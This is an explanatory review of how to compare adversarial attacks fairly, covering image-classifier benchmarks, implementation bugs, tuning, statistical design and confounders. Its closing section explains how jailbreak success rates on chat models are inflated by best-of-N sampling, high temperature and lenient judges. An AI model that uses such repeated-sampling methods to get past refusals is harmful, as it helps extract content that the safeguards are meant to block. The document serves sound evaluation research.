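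The score also depends on which other attacks are in the benchmark. If a third attack needed 0.6 on every image, ε₀ would fall to 0.6. A's optimality would rise to 100% and B's would fall to 0%, even though neither attack had changed. Having only five images exaggerates the effect, but optimality scores from benchmarks with different sets of attacks still aren't comparable.

### The ranking

Cinà and colleagues averaged each attack's optimality over the models for each data set. They used four distance measures, including L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

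| Distance | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first | ImageNet, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% | FMN, 87.5% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD, 98.0% | PDPGD, 97.3% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% | APGD-T, 98.1% |
| L-infinity | APGD-T, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | APGD-T, 99.2% | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2% |

APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and APGD-T aims it at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. The other four search directly for the smallest change. DDN, for instance, adjusts the size of the change separately from its direction.

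σ-zero is the only attack with a clear lead. For the other three measures, the top two attacks are within 2.3 points of each other, and their order sometimes differs between data sets. No attack reached 100%, so running several and keeping the best result for each image still finds smaller changes than running any one alone.

A high-ranking attack can be slow. On ImageNet with L1, APGD beat PDPGD by 0.7 points but took three times as long. VFGA, the fastest L0 attack, fooled the CIFAR-10 models on 94.4% of images but the ImageNet models on only 63.6%.

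None of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size, which suggests that shrinking the steps helps, although these attacks have other features in common. Nearly all the attacks ran on default settings, so the ranking applies to each attack as its library supplies it. A low score may reflect a weak algorithm, poor default settings or a mistake in the code.

### The same attack in different libraries

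The 91% and 26% at the start of this section are the L1 scores of two implementations of APGD on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of times each implementation starts the attack, which is once in the original code and five times in the library ART. Under the query limit, the extra starts used up the queries at one perturbation budget and left too few to search for a smaller budget. ART's default might be harmless in a test without a query limit.

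A different default caused a similar gap on ImageNet. With L-infinity, APGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in the original code. AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original code uses cross-entropy. An attack's original code is therefore not always its strongest version.

Some implementations also waste queries. The original code for FAB (another smallest-change attack) and ART's version of Carlini-Wagner compute the gradients of two class scores separately, although one backward pass on their difference would be enough.

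Cinà and colleagues list five programming errors:

- The original code for BB, an attack that starts from an image the model already gets wrong, crashes if its starting images don't fool the model.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails on a batch of images if a label equals the number of classes.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes with L1, because the code has no case for that measure.
- ART's version of JSMA, an L0 attack, has no untargeted mode, which is really a missing feature.
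- FMN in Foolbox crashes with L0 when it tries to bring the change back within its limit.

These errors stop the attack or rule it out, so a user will notice them. The APGD differences are more dangerous because the attack finishes normally and returns a plausible number.

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 follow-up by Cinà and colleagues, uses these results to examine how far robustness tests can be trusted. It identifies three recurring faults: researchers choose different models and metrics, library developers rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and some attacks get more computing than others. The paper has no new experiments. It mainly recommends auditing an attack's implementation before relying on it, because a model that withstands a badly run attack may be easy to fool with a better one.

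### What tuning gains over the defaults

In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) measured how much tuning improves a single attack, the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). As it runs, FMN adjusts a budget that limits the size of its change to the image. It reduces the budget by up to 5% when the current image fools the model and raises it by up to 5% otherwise. It then takes a step along the gradient and pulls the change back within the budget.

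Mura and colleagues made the attack's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable, which gave 12 versions. For each version and target model, they tried 32 combinations of settings to find the smallest median distance. They spread the first eight over the whole range and used a statistical model of the results so far to choose the rest. They then ran the three best versions on 1,000 images not used for tuning.

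The targets were 12 publicly available robust models, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy for five of them, with L-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The APGD column gives the result for whichever of two losses worked better on each model.

| Target model | FMN, defaults | APGD | FMN, top tuned version |
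|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 74.4% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 67.9% | 65.6% | 65.2% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 64.7% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 63.5% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 61.9% | 60.8% | 59.7% |

With its default settings, FMN lost to APGD on all 12 models. Tuning lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points, and Mura and colleagues report that tuned FMN beat APGD on all but two models. That count uses the best of the three tuned versions on each CIFAR-10 model, chosen after seeing the test results. The version that ranked first during tuning beat APGD on seven models, tied on one and lost on four. Some margins are tiny, and a difference of 0.1 points is a single image.

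On six of the nine CIFAR-10 models, the best version used gradient descent and the same type of schedule as the original FMN, but replaced the loss with DLR. Its initial step size ranged from 0.05 to 0.3, whereas the default is 1. Much of the gain therefore came from changing the loss and a few numerical settings, with the basic algorithm unchanged.

Tuning, which APGD doesn't need, also takes time that a query limit doesn't account for. In a timing test, tuning one version took 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single run of the attack. At that rate, tuning all 12 versions would take about 50 minutes per model.

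### Strong settings for one target may be weak on another

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. An attacker can slightly alter what the agent observes, and the strongest attackers are trained networks with their own learning rates and other settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested whether the same attacker settings work best against different defences.

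They trained agents with six defences and attacked each with 432 configurations of the PA-AD attack. The configurations covered every combination of six learning rates for each of the attacker's two networks, two activation functions, three values of a setting that encourages exploration, and two limits on how fast the attacker's behaviour can change. For each defence, they listed the strongest 5% of configurations, about 22 of the 432. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of configurations two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If two lists of 22 shared five configurations, the similarity would be 5 ÷ 39 = 0.13.

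The lists overlapped little, and Andam and colleagues concluded that an attacker has to be retuned for each defence. Chance could account for part of the mismatch between the lists. If an attacker's strength varies a lot with its random start, the top 22 would change even between two rounds against the same defence. Andam and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The ranking of whole attacks also changed with the defence. The table shows how far each attack, after tuning, lowered the reward of two defended agents on a simulated walking task. A lower reward means a stronger attack.

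| Defence | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Advis | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

Robust SARSA was by far the strongest attack on PA-ATLA, but SA-RL was the strongest on Advis. The standard deviations are between 1,081 and 1,779, so the order on Advis is uncertain.

Earlier studies had tested 30 to 216 attackers per agent, while Andam and colleagues used 2,328. With so many results per agent, the choice of summary statistic matters. In one comparison of five agents, the one that looked best by both mean and median failed catastrophically against some attackers, so Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result or the average of the worst few per cent. A random search over as many as 56 configurations, which needs less compute, never found a stronger attack than the full grid, though it came closer as the number of configurations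 grew.

They also found an error that had spread from one research codebase to those built on it. Some defences train an agent by searching for the altered observation that changes its behaviour most. At the unaltered observation, both that change and its gradient are zero, so the search needs random noise to get started. The faulty code made the noise far too small early in training, so the search hardly moved.

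### When only the new attack is tuned

Authors have a reason to tune their own attack carefully and little reason to do the same for its rivals. The ResNet-18 in the FMN results shows what this can do to a comparison. If APGD were the new attack and its authors ran FMN on its defaults, APGD would appear to win by 2.5 points. In terms of robust accuracy, that gap has two parts:

APGD − default FMN = (APGD − tuned FMN) + (tuned FMN − default FMN)

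−2.5 = +1.4 − 3.9

The first part compares the two attacks with FMN tuned, and FMN is 1.4 points better. The second part is the effect of leaving FMN untuned, which is large enough to reverse the result. Authors could even present tuned FMN as a new attack that beats untuned FMN by 3.9 points.

A lead over untuned rival attacks is convincing only if it is larger than tuning could plausibly produce. For FMN on robust image classifiers, the gains of 1.9 to 3.9 points give a rough idea of how much tuning can add, but the 58-point gap in optimality between two versions of APGD shows that a bad default can have a much larger effect. One warning sign is a rival attack that does clearly worse in the new paper than in a benchmark with the same model and budget.

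### Telling a robust model from a failed attack

Three checks help distinguish a model that is hard to fool from an attack that didn't work properly. The table shows invented robust accuracies, all for the same model and images.

| Check | Attack that works | Attack that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 100 and 1,000 steps | 60%, 52%, 51% | 60%, 52%, 58% |
| Budgets of 8/255, 32/255 and 1 | 51%, 12%, 0% | 51%, 47%, 45% |
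| White-box attack, then query attack | 51%, 56% | 51%, 38% |

**More steps should not weaken the attack.** If the code keeps the best image found so far, extra steps can only help. A rise in robust accuracy, as from 52% to 58% in the table, suggests that the code returns the last image instead, or that the steps are too large. Small rises can be harmless when the step-size schedule depends on the total number of steps, because the longer run then takes a different path. If robust accuracy is still falling steeply at the largest number of steps, the attack hasn't converged, and the model's true robust accuracy is probably much lower.

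**An unlimited budget should give full success.** With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the entire image, so robust accuracy should reach 0%. If it levels off above zero as the budget grows, the attack is failing. In AttackBench, BB fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only 38.3% of images, even with no limit on the L2 change. It used about 660 of its 2,000 queries on average, so the query limit can't explain all the failures. DeepFool's success rate was 98.6% in Foolbox but 84.9% in ART, which suggests that the code or its defaults are responsible. For attacks that report distances, a missing or impossibly large distance is a sign of failure, as with the sigmoid networks in Hulderson's thesis.

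**A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one.** If a query attack or examples transferred from another model produce a lower robust accuracy than a white-box attack with the same budget and goal, gradient masking is a likely cause. Comparing the attacks image by image is more sensitive than comparing totals. Each image on which only the query attack succeeds proves that the white-box attack missed an adversarial example within the budget. A few such images are normal, since no attack in AttackBench was the best on every image.

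An attack can pass all three checks and still be too weak, especially against a model with random elements. *QShield* (Azimi, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studied an image classifier that combines an ordinary network with a small quantum circuit and adds random noise to its input. Under eight attacks run with their library's default settings, the classifier looked more robust than an ordinary network in 94 of 96 comparisons.

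The noise changes the model's gradient slightly each time, so an attack that uses a single gradient may follow a direction that no longer works on the next try. Averaging the gradient over many random draws solves this problem. Azimi and colleagues designed 30 attacks around how the model works, including some that average in this way. Against these attacks, the model's robustness advantage shrank to between 2.7 and 7.2 percentage points on average. An ordinary network trained with the same noise was equally robust, so the quantum circuit had not added any robustness.

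## Running a comparison that separates the attack from the target

An attack can pass every check in the previous section and still owe a good score to an easy target. Researchers can rule this out by running both attacks on the same trained model M, which measures f(A₁, M) − f(A₂, M) directly. A full comparison has six steps:

1. Fix the question, the data and the scoring rule.
2. Choose the target models.
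3. Run every attack on the same trained models and the same inputs.
4. Give each attack equal tuning.
5. Repeat the experiment over several training runs of each target.
6. Analyse the difference between the attacks within each model.

### Question, inputs and scoring rule

The ranking of attacks can change with the target, so an experiment probably can't establish which attack is stronger in general. It can answer a narrower question, such as which attack finds the smaller L2 change on ordinarily trained digit classifiers. Researchers should therefore specify the type of model, the attacker's goal and access, and the measure when they pose the question.

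The inputs should be ones that every target classifies correctly before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses such a set, so that a model's ordinary errors don't count as successful attacks. But the set leaves out the hardest inputs and shrinks as the number of targets grows.

Testing attacks on different inputs can hide a real difference between them. In an example in the RobustBench instructions, Croce and colleagues run a cut-down version of AutoAttack on 50 images and measure a robust accuracy of 52%. The same model has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on their leaderboard, which uses the full, stronger version. The weaker attack gave the lower figure because a sample of 50 images has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

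The perturbation budget should be large enough for differences between attacks to show up in their scores. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that most targeted transfer attacks score nearly 0% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and therefore uses 16/255 for its main targeted test.

Researchers can also fix the success rate and compare how visible the changes are. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) varies the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compares attacks where each succeeds about 63% of the time. At that rate, PS Attack scored 0.320 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference, and the CAME attack scored 0.156. Comparing success rates alone would not show this difference.

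### The same models, with equal tuning

Two papers that name the same architecture may have attacked different models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, point out that the torchvision library has updated its ResNet weights and that the new versions are more robust, so "torchvision's ResNet-50" could mean either version. They also recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because saving rounds the pixel values, which can undo part of a very fine change.

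Tuning attacks equally doesn't mean giving them identical settings. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), which tested attacks on commercial image-recognition services, set the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence to 0 because the other attacks had no such setting. The paper warns that its conclusions about the attacks hold only for the chosen settings, and that an attacker might prefer a higher confidence. Ravikumar and colleagues' transfer tests showed that the choice of confidence can matter a great deal.

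A fairer comparison gives each attack the same number of tuning trials and the same total compute per trial. For example, researchers might tune each attack with 32 trials on 100 images, then freeze its settings and test it on 1,000 other images. They can tune separately for each target or once for all targets, as long as they do the same for every attack.

The surrogate also needs tuning in transfer attacks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* estimates that restricting attackers to undefended surrogates understates the expected loss of accuracy by 12.58 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet.

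### Choosing the target models

There are three main choices of target, and they differ in what they can show and what they cost.

| Targets | What the comparison can show | What it leaves open | Networks to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard model | Which attack does better on that model | Whether the ranking holds elsewhere | None, if the weights are public |
| A shared set of published models | Whether the ranking holds across existing models | Which training setting causes a change in ranking | None |
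| A grid of new models | How the ranking changes with each setting | Whether the ranking holds outside the grid | 48, for four settings with two values each and three training runs |

Testing every attack on one standard model removes the target as a confounder, and it takes few enough resources to be practical for any paper that introduces an attack. But the result applies only to that model. For instance, the ranking of Zimmer and Karame's two attacks reversed when the target's learning rate changed.

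Attacks can also overfit to the few models that researchers keep reusing. Croce and colleagues report that researchers commonly test new L-infinity attacks on two well-known defended models per data set. They consider this too few, and suspect that some attacks have already overfitted to those models.

The best-known shared set of published models is RobustBench's, which lists more than 120 evaluated models on its site and offers more than 80 for download through a single library. Its maintainers last changed the code in March 2025 and released the latest version, 1.1.1, in April 2025, according to a repository record from September 2025. The top model on its CIFAR-10 list for L-infinity is a WideResNet-94-16 with a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

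The leaderboard tests every entry with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn: two versions of APGD, then FAB and Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier ones failed. The leaderboard ranks models, so a researcher who wants to rank attacks has to download the models and run the attacks on them.

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, contain no random elements and don't solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. These rules make standard attacks more reliable, but how attacks rank on the accepted models is weak evidence of how they would rank on randomised defences. The rules also don't prevent every problem. On one accepted model, Croce and colleagues reduced robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40% by giving Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one.

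The models are also too similar to count as independent tests. All of the top ten on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity list use a WideResNet, either alone or combined with another network. If two equally good attacks were compared on ten unrelated models, one or the other would win on at least nine of them about 2% of the time. With ten closely related models, this could happen far more often.

Results may also be biased towards new attacks. Developers know that AutoAttack will determine their model's place on the leaderboard, so they may favour designs that happen to resist its four attacks. On those models, a new attack could look better than APGD or FAB partly because nobody has yet designed against it.

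Researchers can train a grid of new target models, varying the settings most likely to matter, such as stride, pooling size, optimiser and learning rate. Two values for each of these four settings give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Training each combination three times produces 48 networks, and every attack has to run on all of them.

A grid can show which setting changed the ranking, unlike a published set. It should include both ordinary and adversarial training if the question covers both. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly pairs robust and non-robust models with the same architecture to separate the effect of robust training from that of architecture.

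Researchers can halve the number of models they train by using only half of the combinations, chosen so that each value still appears equally often. However, they then can't tell some joint effects of the settings apart.

For most new attacks, testing on a varied selection of published models is a reasonable minimum. A small grid is worth the extra work when the ranking of attacks changes between those models, or when the authors claim that their attack is stronger on a whole class of models.

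### How many training runs are enough

Suppose two attacks are each tested on their own group of n networks, all trained with the same settings from different random starts. If the mean distance varies between training runs with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. This requires Δ to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so the number of networks in each group is

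n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² ÷ Δ² ≈ 15.7 × (σ ÷ Δ)²

Burkard and Lagesse measured a σ of 0.03 on LeNet. At that σ, detecting a difference of 0.03 would require about 16 networks per attack. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would require 2, rounded up from the formula's 1.4.

The second figure is too low because the formula assumes that σ is known. If the researchers have to estimate σ from two networks per group, an ordinary t-test has a power of only about 45%. With three per group, power rises to about 86%. For the smaller difference, having to estimate σ only raises the number of networks needed per group from 16 to 17.

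When two papers each train only one network, the formula with n = 1 gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.12, even if all their settings match. The number of networks needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. The LeNet models in Hulderson's thesis had a standard deviation of 0.72, so detecting a difference of 0.1 would take more than 800 networks per group.

### Attacking the same networks with both attacks

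Most of this noise disappears if both attacks run on every network. A network that happens to be hard to fool tends to raise both attacks' distances, so the difference between them changes little. The invented results below show this effect.

| Network | Attack A | Attack B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.22 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 2.27 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2.27 | 2.23 | 0.04 |
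| Mean | 2.28 | 2.25 | 0.03 |

The eight distances come from four networks, so the correct analysis uses the four differences in the last column. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.017 to 0.043, so attack B needs a smaller change. If the distances had come from eight separate networks, the interval would have run from about −0.02 to 0.08, and the attacks could have been equally strong.

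The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the two attacks' distances across training runs. When both attacks have the same spread, the variance of the difference within a network is 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the number of networks becomes

n ≈ 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × (σ ÷ Δ)²

The table applies this to a difference of 0.03 with a spread of 0.03. The last column allows for having to estimate the spread.

| Design | Networks in total, by the formula | With a t-test |
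|---|---|---|
| Separate networks for each attack | 32 | 34 |
| Shared networks, ρ = 0 | 16 | 18 |
| Shared networks, ρ = 0.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Shared networks, ρ = 0.9 | 2 | 4 |

Burkard and Lagesse ran only one attack, so ρ can't be estimated from their results. A pilot with a few networks can provide a rough estimate. The correlation could even be negative if, for example, gradient masking makes some networks harder for one attack but easier for the other. Even then, the formula implies that sharing networks never requires more networks in total than training separate groups.

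The same approach works for images. Suppose two attacks, A and B, run on one model and the same 1,000 images. A alone succeeds on 40 images, B alone succeeds on 20, and both succeed or both fail on the other 940. A's success rate is 2 percentage points higher, with a standard error of √(40 + 20 − 20²/1,000) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.8 points. If each attack ran on a separate set of 1,000 images and success rates were near 50%, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, which is too large to detect the difference.

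Attacking more images can't replace training more networks. Ten networks attacked on 1,000 images each don't provide 10,000 independent results, because the results from one network share its random initialisation. A simple solution is to average each network's results and then analyse the ten averages. If the only target is a single published model, the images are the only source of repetition, and the conclusion covers only that model.

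### Reporting a ranking that depends on the target

When the gap between two attacks differs from one target to another, statisticians call it an interaction. For attacks A and B on models M₁ and M₂, its size is

[f(A, M₁) − f(B, M₁)] − [f(A, M₂) − f(B, M₂)]

In their study of adversarial training, Pang and colleagues attacked two networks with PGD and with RayS, a query attack that uses only the predicted label. The table gives the robust accuracy they reported, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

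| Target | PGD | RayS | PGD − RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.58% | 53.34% | +0.24 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.60% | 60.07% | −3.47 |

The interaction is 0.24 − (−3.47) = 3.71 points. The average gap of −1.6 points would make PGD look moderately stronger, which is true of neither network. It is better to report the networks separately, with PGD 3.5 points stronger on the WideResNet and about equal to RayS on the ResNet.

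One network of each kind would be weak evidence for this, but Pang and colleagues also trained both with four levels of label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain. Across all five versions, the gap stayed between +0.24 and +0.75 on the ResNet and between −2.97 and −3.47 on the WideResNet. The five versions aren't repeats with identical settings, but chance is unlikely to explain such consistent gaps.

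Detecting an interaction takes twice as many networks of each type as detecting a single gap of the same size, because an interaction is the difference between two gaps and so has twice the variance. Large benchmarks also produce some false alarms. Ten attacks form 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two of these pairs would appear different even if all ten attacks were equally strong.

For distances, the result can also depend on whether researchers compare differences or ratios. If attack A needs a distance of 1.0 and attack B needs 1.2 on one model, and they need 2.0 and 2.4 on another, the difference doubles but B needs 20% more on both models. Researchers should decide in advance which scale they will use, although a ranking that reverses between models is an interaction on either scale.

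### Weight decay and the ranking of defences

Comparisons of defences have the same confounder, because training settings also differ from paper to paper. Pang and colleagues listed the settings in 21 papers on adversarial training for CIFAR-10. Training ran for between 30 and 300 passes through the data, and the batch size ranged from 32 to 256. Four papers used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005.

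On a WideResNet-34-10, reducing weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 lowered robust accuracy by over 7 points under PGD (from 56.60% to 49.45%) and by 5.8 points under AutoAttack. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed, from 86.07% to 85.87%, so the usual check on a model's quality would not have shown the drop in robustness.

A loss of this size can reverse a comparison. TRADES, an influential version of adversarial training, originally used a weight decay of 0.0002. A later study used 0.0005 for standard adversarial training and stopped training before robust accuracy began to fall. In benchmarks, standard adversarial training with early stopping then appeared to match nearly every proposed improvement, including TRADES. The table gives Pang and colleagues' AutoAttack results for both methods at both weight decays, on the same architecture.

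| Training method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

With each method's own setting, standard training appears to be 1.3 points better (52.19% against 50.94%). With matched settings, TRADES is ahead at both weight decays, by 2.2 points at the lower and 1.6 at the higher. Pang and colleagues report one result for each combination, so the exact margins are uncertain. TRADES was about 2 points less accurate on unaltered images.

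The best retrained TRADES models reached about 54%, then a record on AutoAttack's leaderboard. The current leader's 73.71% is almost 20 points higher, but it comes from a much larger network, and the leaderboard doesn't hold training settings constant across entries. It lists the architecture and marks the use of extra data but has no column for weight decay. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the rise comes from better methods.

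### Transformers and convolutional networks

A transformer divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. Early comparisons found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but Bai, Mei and colleagues objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) that the networks differed in size and training. One common comparison was between a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters and a transformer with about 86 million.

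Bai and colleagues compared the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of about 22 million parameters. They trained both adversarially on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data and attacked them with a budget of 4/255.

| Network | Activation function | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 40.27% | 35.51% |
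| DeiT-S | GELU | 40.32% | 35.50% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative that transformers normally use, removed the transformer's entire 9-point lead under AutoAttack. A reader who saw only the first and third rows would have attributed that lead to the architecture.

The two networks still didn't share a full training recipe. DeiT-S used the AdamW optimiser and strong data augmentation, which alters the training images in random ways. The ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the ResNet-50's optimiser and augmentation, its robust accuracy under PGD fell to 31.9%. With these settings and GELU in both networks, the ResNet-50 would outperform DeiT-S by about 8 points.

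Identical settings would therefore have favoured the ResNet, as the original settings had favoured the transformer. The two networks tie when each has settings that suit it. This is a reasonable basis for comparison, but it depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for each network's settings.

Results under the Texture Patch Attack, which pastes small textured patches onto the image, depended instead on the data augmentation used to train the target. With ordinary training, 19.7% of ResNet-50's predictions and 47.7% of DeiT-S's stayed correct under the attack. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised its figure to 49.1%, slightly above DeiT-S's. Adding a second form of augmentation raised it to 52.4%.

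Later leaderboard results don't settle the question, because the entries differ in size, date and training, the same problems that Bai and colleagues had criticised. The best transformer in Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, an XCiT-L12 from 2022, has a robust accuracy of 57.58%, well below the leading convolutional network.

### Transfer attacks with equal numbers of copies

Many transfer attacks make several randomly altered copies of the image at each step and average the gradients. This helps the adversarial images transfer to other models, but each extra copy takes more computation. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers proposing newer attacks had used many copies for their own method and only one for older methods.

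The comparison was between VT, which adds random noise to copies of the input image, and the older DI, which resizes and pads them. Both attacks generated adversarial examples on an Inception-v3 network, and the examples were then tested on a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

VT appears to lead by 3.2 points, but it trails by 7.8 when both attacks use 20 copies. In tests of five attacks of this type with equal numbers of copies, DI and TI, the two oldest, consistently did best.

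Comparing attacks at a fixed number of steps can also be unfair. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum-based attacks converged within 10 steps and sometimes transferred less well after that, because they overfitted to the surrogate. Other types of attack needed more steps. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps so that readers can see whether each attack had converged.

Even with equal settings, the ranking of the attacks depended on the target. Against an undefended DenseNet-121, DI succeeded on 99.0% of images and the momentum attack MI on 85.7%. Against DiffPure, a defence that cleans the image with a generative model before classifying it, DI succeeded on 16.1% and MI on 21.4%. DI went from 13.3 points ahead of MI to 5.3 points behind, an interaction of 18.6 points.

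In 2026, Wang and colleagues evaluated more than 100 transfer attacks, by default using the same perturbation budget, step size and number of steps for each. Several newer attacks still failed to beat older ones. VT combined with momentum averaged a 52.7% success rate, compared with 39.9% for the later AdaMSI-FGM and 36.3% for AI-FGTM.

In Wang and colleagues' results, VT (52.7%) also beat DI (49.6%), reversing Zhao and colleagues' order. This may be because Wang and colleagues used momentum in both attacks and a different surrogate. Unequal numbers of copies may also have contributed, since attacks with the same step limit can do different amounts of work per step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many recent attacks gain strength by computing more gradients, and ask authors to report how much computation their attacks use.

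The averages can also mislead, because they include the surrogate itself, on which nearly every attack succeeds. The single-step FGSM averages 30.3% and its iterative version 27.7%, a gap of 2.6 points. Without the surrogate, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%, and the gap grows to 7 points.

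## Comparing attack success rates on language models

Unequal effort also distorts comparisons of attacks on chat models. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a chat model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Researchers run the jailbreak on a list of such requests and report the attack success rate. They don't usually limit how far an attack may change the wording, so they have no adversarial distance to report alongside the success rate.

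For language models, the target M in the notation f(A, s, M, D, J) also includes settings that users can change after training, such as the system prompt, the temperature and the limit on response length. The system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. The temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word, so at any temperature above 0 the same request can get different responses. The scoring rule J needs a judge to decide whether a response is harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

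Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities worth comparing and measure those quantities accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a hypothetical drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients wouldn't make that comparison meaningful.

### One response against the best of 392

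Their main case is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an older one, GCG. They generated one response per request for GCG but 392 for Generation Exploitation, eight under each of 49 combinations of settings such as temperature. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge evaluated only that one.

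Extra responses raise the success rate just as restarts do for attacks on image classifiers. If each response has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. A method with that 1% chance could therefore score far above GCG's 0.31 under the rule Huang and colleagues applied to their own method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would score 392 of the 500 prompts GCG produces on the way to its final one.

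They also repeated the experiment, sampling 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every combination of settings. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

Temperature can change the success rate over many tries even when the rate for one try stays the same. In an invented example with ten requests, two always succeed at a low temperature and eight never do, so the success rate is 20% whether each request gets one try or 49. At a higher temperature, the first two succeed 80% of the time and the other eight 5% of the time. The average for one try is still 20%, but the rate for 49 tries rises to 94%, because a request with a 5% chance per try will usually succeed at least once in 49 tries.

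### Asking the same question again

An attack that gets 50 tries should at least beat the unmodified request with 50 tries. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, allowing each jailbreak about 50 tries but the unmodified requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests had a success rate of 0.31, the best jailbreak 0.88, and most of the other jailbreaks less than 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the same 160 unmodified requests, at a temperature of 2.0, and measured a success rate of 0.83.

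The two studies used different judges, so the remaining gap of 0.05 means little. Some of the requests were also a poor test of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the policy they were supposed to violate, and found that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B. The test used three judges and a temperature of 0.8, the software's default.

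| Judge | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 0% | 50% |

An informal manual check put the rate for 100 responses at about 42%. Repetition alone therefore seems to produce some harmful responses, but a lenient judge greatly overcounts them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing unmodified requests with the same settings and number of responses as the attack.

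### When more tries change the ranking

Even when two attacks get the same number of tries per request, which one does better can depend on that number, because one may gain more from repetition. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model from OpenAI. ADV-LLM did better with one try per request, but a simpler attack had overtaken it by 15 tries.

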